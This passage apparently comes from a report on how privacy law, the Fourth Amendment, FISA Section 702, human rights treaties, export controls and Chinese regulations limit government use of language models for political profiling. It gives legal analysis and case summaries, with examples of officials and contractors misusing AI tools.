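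The same amendment added two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. Both concern sexual imagery, so the gap for political profiling from text remains.

### The American Privacy Act

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how someone exercises First Amendment rights, such as speech and protest. Congress passed the Act after Senator Ervin's hearings on the Army's surveillance of civilians, and wrote this rule with political files in mind. A list of a president's critics, with their posts attached, would be such a record.

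An agency may keep such a record if a statute expressly authorises it, if the person agrees, or if the record is pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity. Courts disagree about how long the law enforcement exception lasts. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Washington let the FBI keep records that had been pertinent when it collected them. In 2019 a federal appeals court in California ordered the FBI to delete a memo on the editors of the website Antiwar.com because the bureau no longer had a law enforcement reason to keep it. Language models make this disagreement more important because they make old files much easier to search.

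The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents. Mahmoud Khalil and Yunseo Chung, who had green cards, could invoke it, but Rümeysa Öztürk, who was on a student visa, could not. The Act also doesn't apply to local police.

People who suspect that the government has profiled them may struggle to get a court to hear their case. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court voted five to four to reject a challenge to the Army's surveillance programme. The majority held that the plaintiffs could not sue merely because the programme discouraged free speech, without showing a more specific harm. The visa cases involved arrests and deportation proceedings, but people whom a model has added to a list without their knowledge may have no such harm to show.

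### Buying data without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment, which protects people in the United States against unreasonable searches, limits what the government can demand from companies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location records. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the Court extended this reasoning to shorter periods because even a brief record could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

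Agencies argue that these rulings cover only data they compel a company to disclose, as Just Security explains. They don't ask a judge before buying similar records from a broker. An official who wants to know who attended a rally can therefore buy phone location data and have a model combine it with the phone owners' posts.

In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act with support from both parties. The bill would have stopped agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never took it up. A similar proposal, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was pending in 2026.

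Executive rules leave much to the agencies' discretion. A 2024 framework for intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of "sensitive" purchased data, but lets each agency decide whether a dataset contains a "substantial" amount of Americans' personal information. On 5 June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. Its replacement requires AI use to respect civil liberties and privacy law without specifying how, and leaves the details to a framework due in September.

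### Searching data the government already has

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages to and from Americans, without a separate court order for each target. There were nearly 350,000 targets in 2025. The court that supervises the programme found "persistent and widespread" violations in the FBI's searches of the resulting databases, including searches for people arrested at protests, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*.

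Running a language model over such a database may not count as a new search, because Fourth Amendment law mainly governs how the government gets information. Officers who have lawfully obtained letters can usually read them again without asking a judge. But a model can find things in old material that nobody noticed before. For example, a model asked who organised a march could connect ten messages with an email about borrowing a van that an analyst might have skipped in 2020.

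Some judges think searching data that has already been collected can need its own justification. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* reports that a 2019 appeals court opinion and a December 2024 ruling in the same case support this view for searches about Americans in Section 702 data. The surveillance court has rejected that view.

The privacy rules for these databases were also designed for an older way of working. Special limits apply when an analyst searches for an American by name, email address or another identifier, and the system records the search term. An analyst who asks a model "Who is planning a protest?" may get an American's name without entering an identifier. Intelligence reports usually replace Americans' names with labels, and officials must formally request the names, but a model might infer them from the rest of the report.

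Language models could also weaken retention limits. Agencies must generally delete unreviewed material about Americans after five years, unless a senior official finds in writing that it has intelligence value. A model could draft thousands of such findings for the official to sign. Just Security presents these as risks, not documented practice. Congress could reduce them, for instance by applying the limits to any question that returns information about an American, whatever the analyst typed.

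Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continued. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) explains that the surveillance court had already approved the programme until March 2027. A month later, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found that lawmakers seemed in no hurry to restore the law. Two senior Republican senators had suggested that the administration draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary, according to the Congressional Research Service.

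Even a permanent end to Section 702 would leave Executive Order 12333 in force, which allows bulk collection abroad without court supervision. Under one programme, the National Security Agency recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. When the FBI searches this kind of data for information about Americans, it doesn't have to follow the rules specific to Section 702 searches.

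### Human rights treaties and their exemptions

Most countries have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy, expression and peaceful assembly. A government may generally interfere with these rights only if the interference has a basis in clear, public law (legality), is needed for a legitimate aim (necessity), and causes no more harm than that aim justifies (proportionality).

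The police chief's scoring of a town's residents as "high-risk" would probably fail the legality test, because nobody could have known which behaviour would raise their score. A search that flags 9,999 harmless people to find 99 protest organisers would be hard to defend as proportionate. If the protest is peaceful, stopping it isn't a legitimate aim, so better accuracy would not make the search lawful.

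The European Court of Human Rights has applied such tests to police use of protesters' data. In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), it ruled that British police had violated the privacy of a peaceful activist in his nineties by keeping records of him in a database on "domestic extremism". In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), it ruled against Russia for using face recognition to find and arrest a man who had staged a peaceful solo protest on the Moscow metro. Neither case involved a language model, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. Enforcement is a bigger problem, since the Council of Europe, which the court is part of, had expelled Russia the year before the *Glukhin* ruling.

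The Council of Europe also drew up the first binding international treaty on AI, which it opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But under Article 3(2), they need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests. Those activities must still respect international human rights law, so the treaty adds little to an intelligence agency's existing obligations.

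Harrison and Wisniak warn that repressive governments could identify exiles by exploiting agreements on cybercrime and terrorism that oblige countries to share information. The UN's new cybercrime convention lets a country refuse a request if it has strong reasons to believe the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, but officials would have to recognise that purpose behind a request that may mention only fraud or extremism.

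### Export controls on tools and chips

Export controls can keep some surveillance products away from repressive governments. Under a 2021 EU regulation, a company needs a licence to export a cyber-surveillance product, even one that is not on the EU's control list, if the authorities have told the company that the buyer may use it for internal repression. The regulation covers products "specially designed" for covert surveillance. A platform built to track activists could fit that description, but a general language model would not, and export rules usually exempt software that anyone can download. The consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system for the local intelligence service, so no finished product had to cross a border.

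Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods that few companies can make. American restrictions on chip sales to China may have slowed Geedge's work on profiling, but they serve mainly military and economic aims and can change with trade policy. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the A800s Geedge had, to approved customers in China. Western controls also do little to stop Chinese companies from selling surveillance products to other governments.

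### Monitoring as a legal duty in China

Chinese companies can break the law by failing to monitor their users. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires internet services to check users' real identities, keep network logs for at least six months, and stop and report forbidden content. They must also give technical support to the police and state security agencies. A separate law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work.

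Rules from 2023 impose similar duties on public chatbots and other generative AI services. Their output must not incite subversion or undermine national unity. If a provider finds someone using the service for illegal activity, it must act against the user, keep records and report to the authorities. Chinese courts have convicted critics of "inciting subversion" for what they wrote online, so a chatbot company may have to report a user who asks for help with a petition or an essay. Under its own policy, Anthropic banned Chinese police who compiled files on critics, but a Chinese provider could be obliged to help them.

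China also has a fairly strict privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. It gives extra protection to data such as religious beliefs, biometrics and movements, but it doesn't name political opinions. The law restricts companies much more than state security agencies, because state bodies may process the data they need for their legal duties and don't have to tell the people concerned if telling them would interfere with those duties.

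Officials who misuse data can still be punished, though usually by their superiors. After bank depositors' health codes turned red in Henan in 2022, the Communist Party's disciplinary body in Zhengzhou punished five officials. The depositors could not have asked a court to strike down the rules behind the codes as unconstitutional, because Chinese courts have no such power.
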